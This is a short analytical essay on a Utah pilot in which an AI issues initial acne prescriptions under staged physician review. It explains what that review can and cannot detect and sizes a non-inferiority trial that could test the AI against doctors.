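In October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

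Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using a cream. Reviewing physicians can catch a treatment that doesn't fit the recorded symptoms, a clash with a known allergy, or a photo that shows another skin disease. Their reviews can also show how often they disagree with the AI, although a physician who has already seen its choice may be too ready to accept it.

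The reviews cover too few prescriptions to rule out uncommon mistakes or harms. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without a mistake, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of occurring even once among 500. If 2% of all prescriptions were wrong and the later weekly sample contained 20, the sample would contain no mistakes in about two weeks out of three.

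Reviewing prescriptions cannot show whether the acne cleared, because creams often take two to three months to work and the physician checks the decision long before that. The reviews also miss patients who stopped treatment because their skin burned, and those who didn't mention a pregnancy, which matters if the list includes retinoids. They cannot show how the same people would have done with a doctor, or with no prescription.

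A trial could answer most of these questions at modest cost, because acne often improves and it is easy to ask patients whether it has. Suppose 60% of patients improve after seeing a doctor, and the state would accept a rate up to ten percentage points lower in exchange for easier access. A non-inferiority trial would then need about 380 patients per group, or 760 in all. The pilot's first two stages already cover 500.
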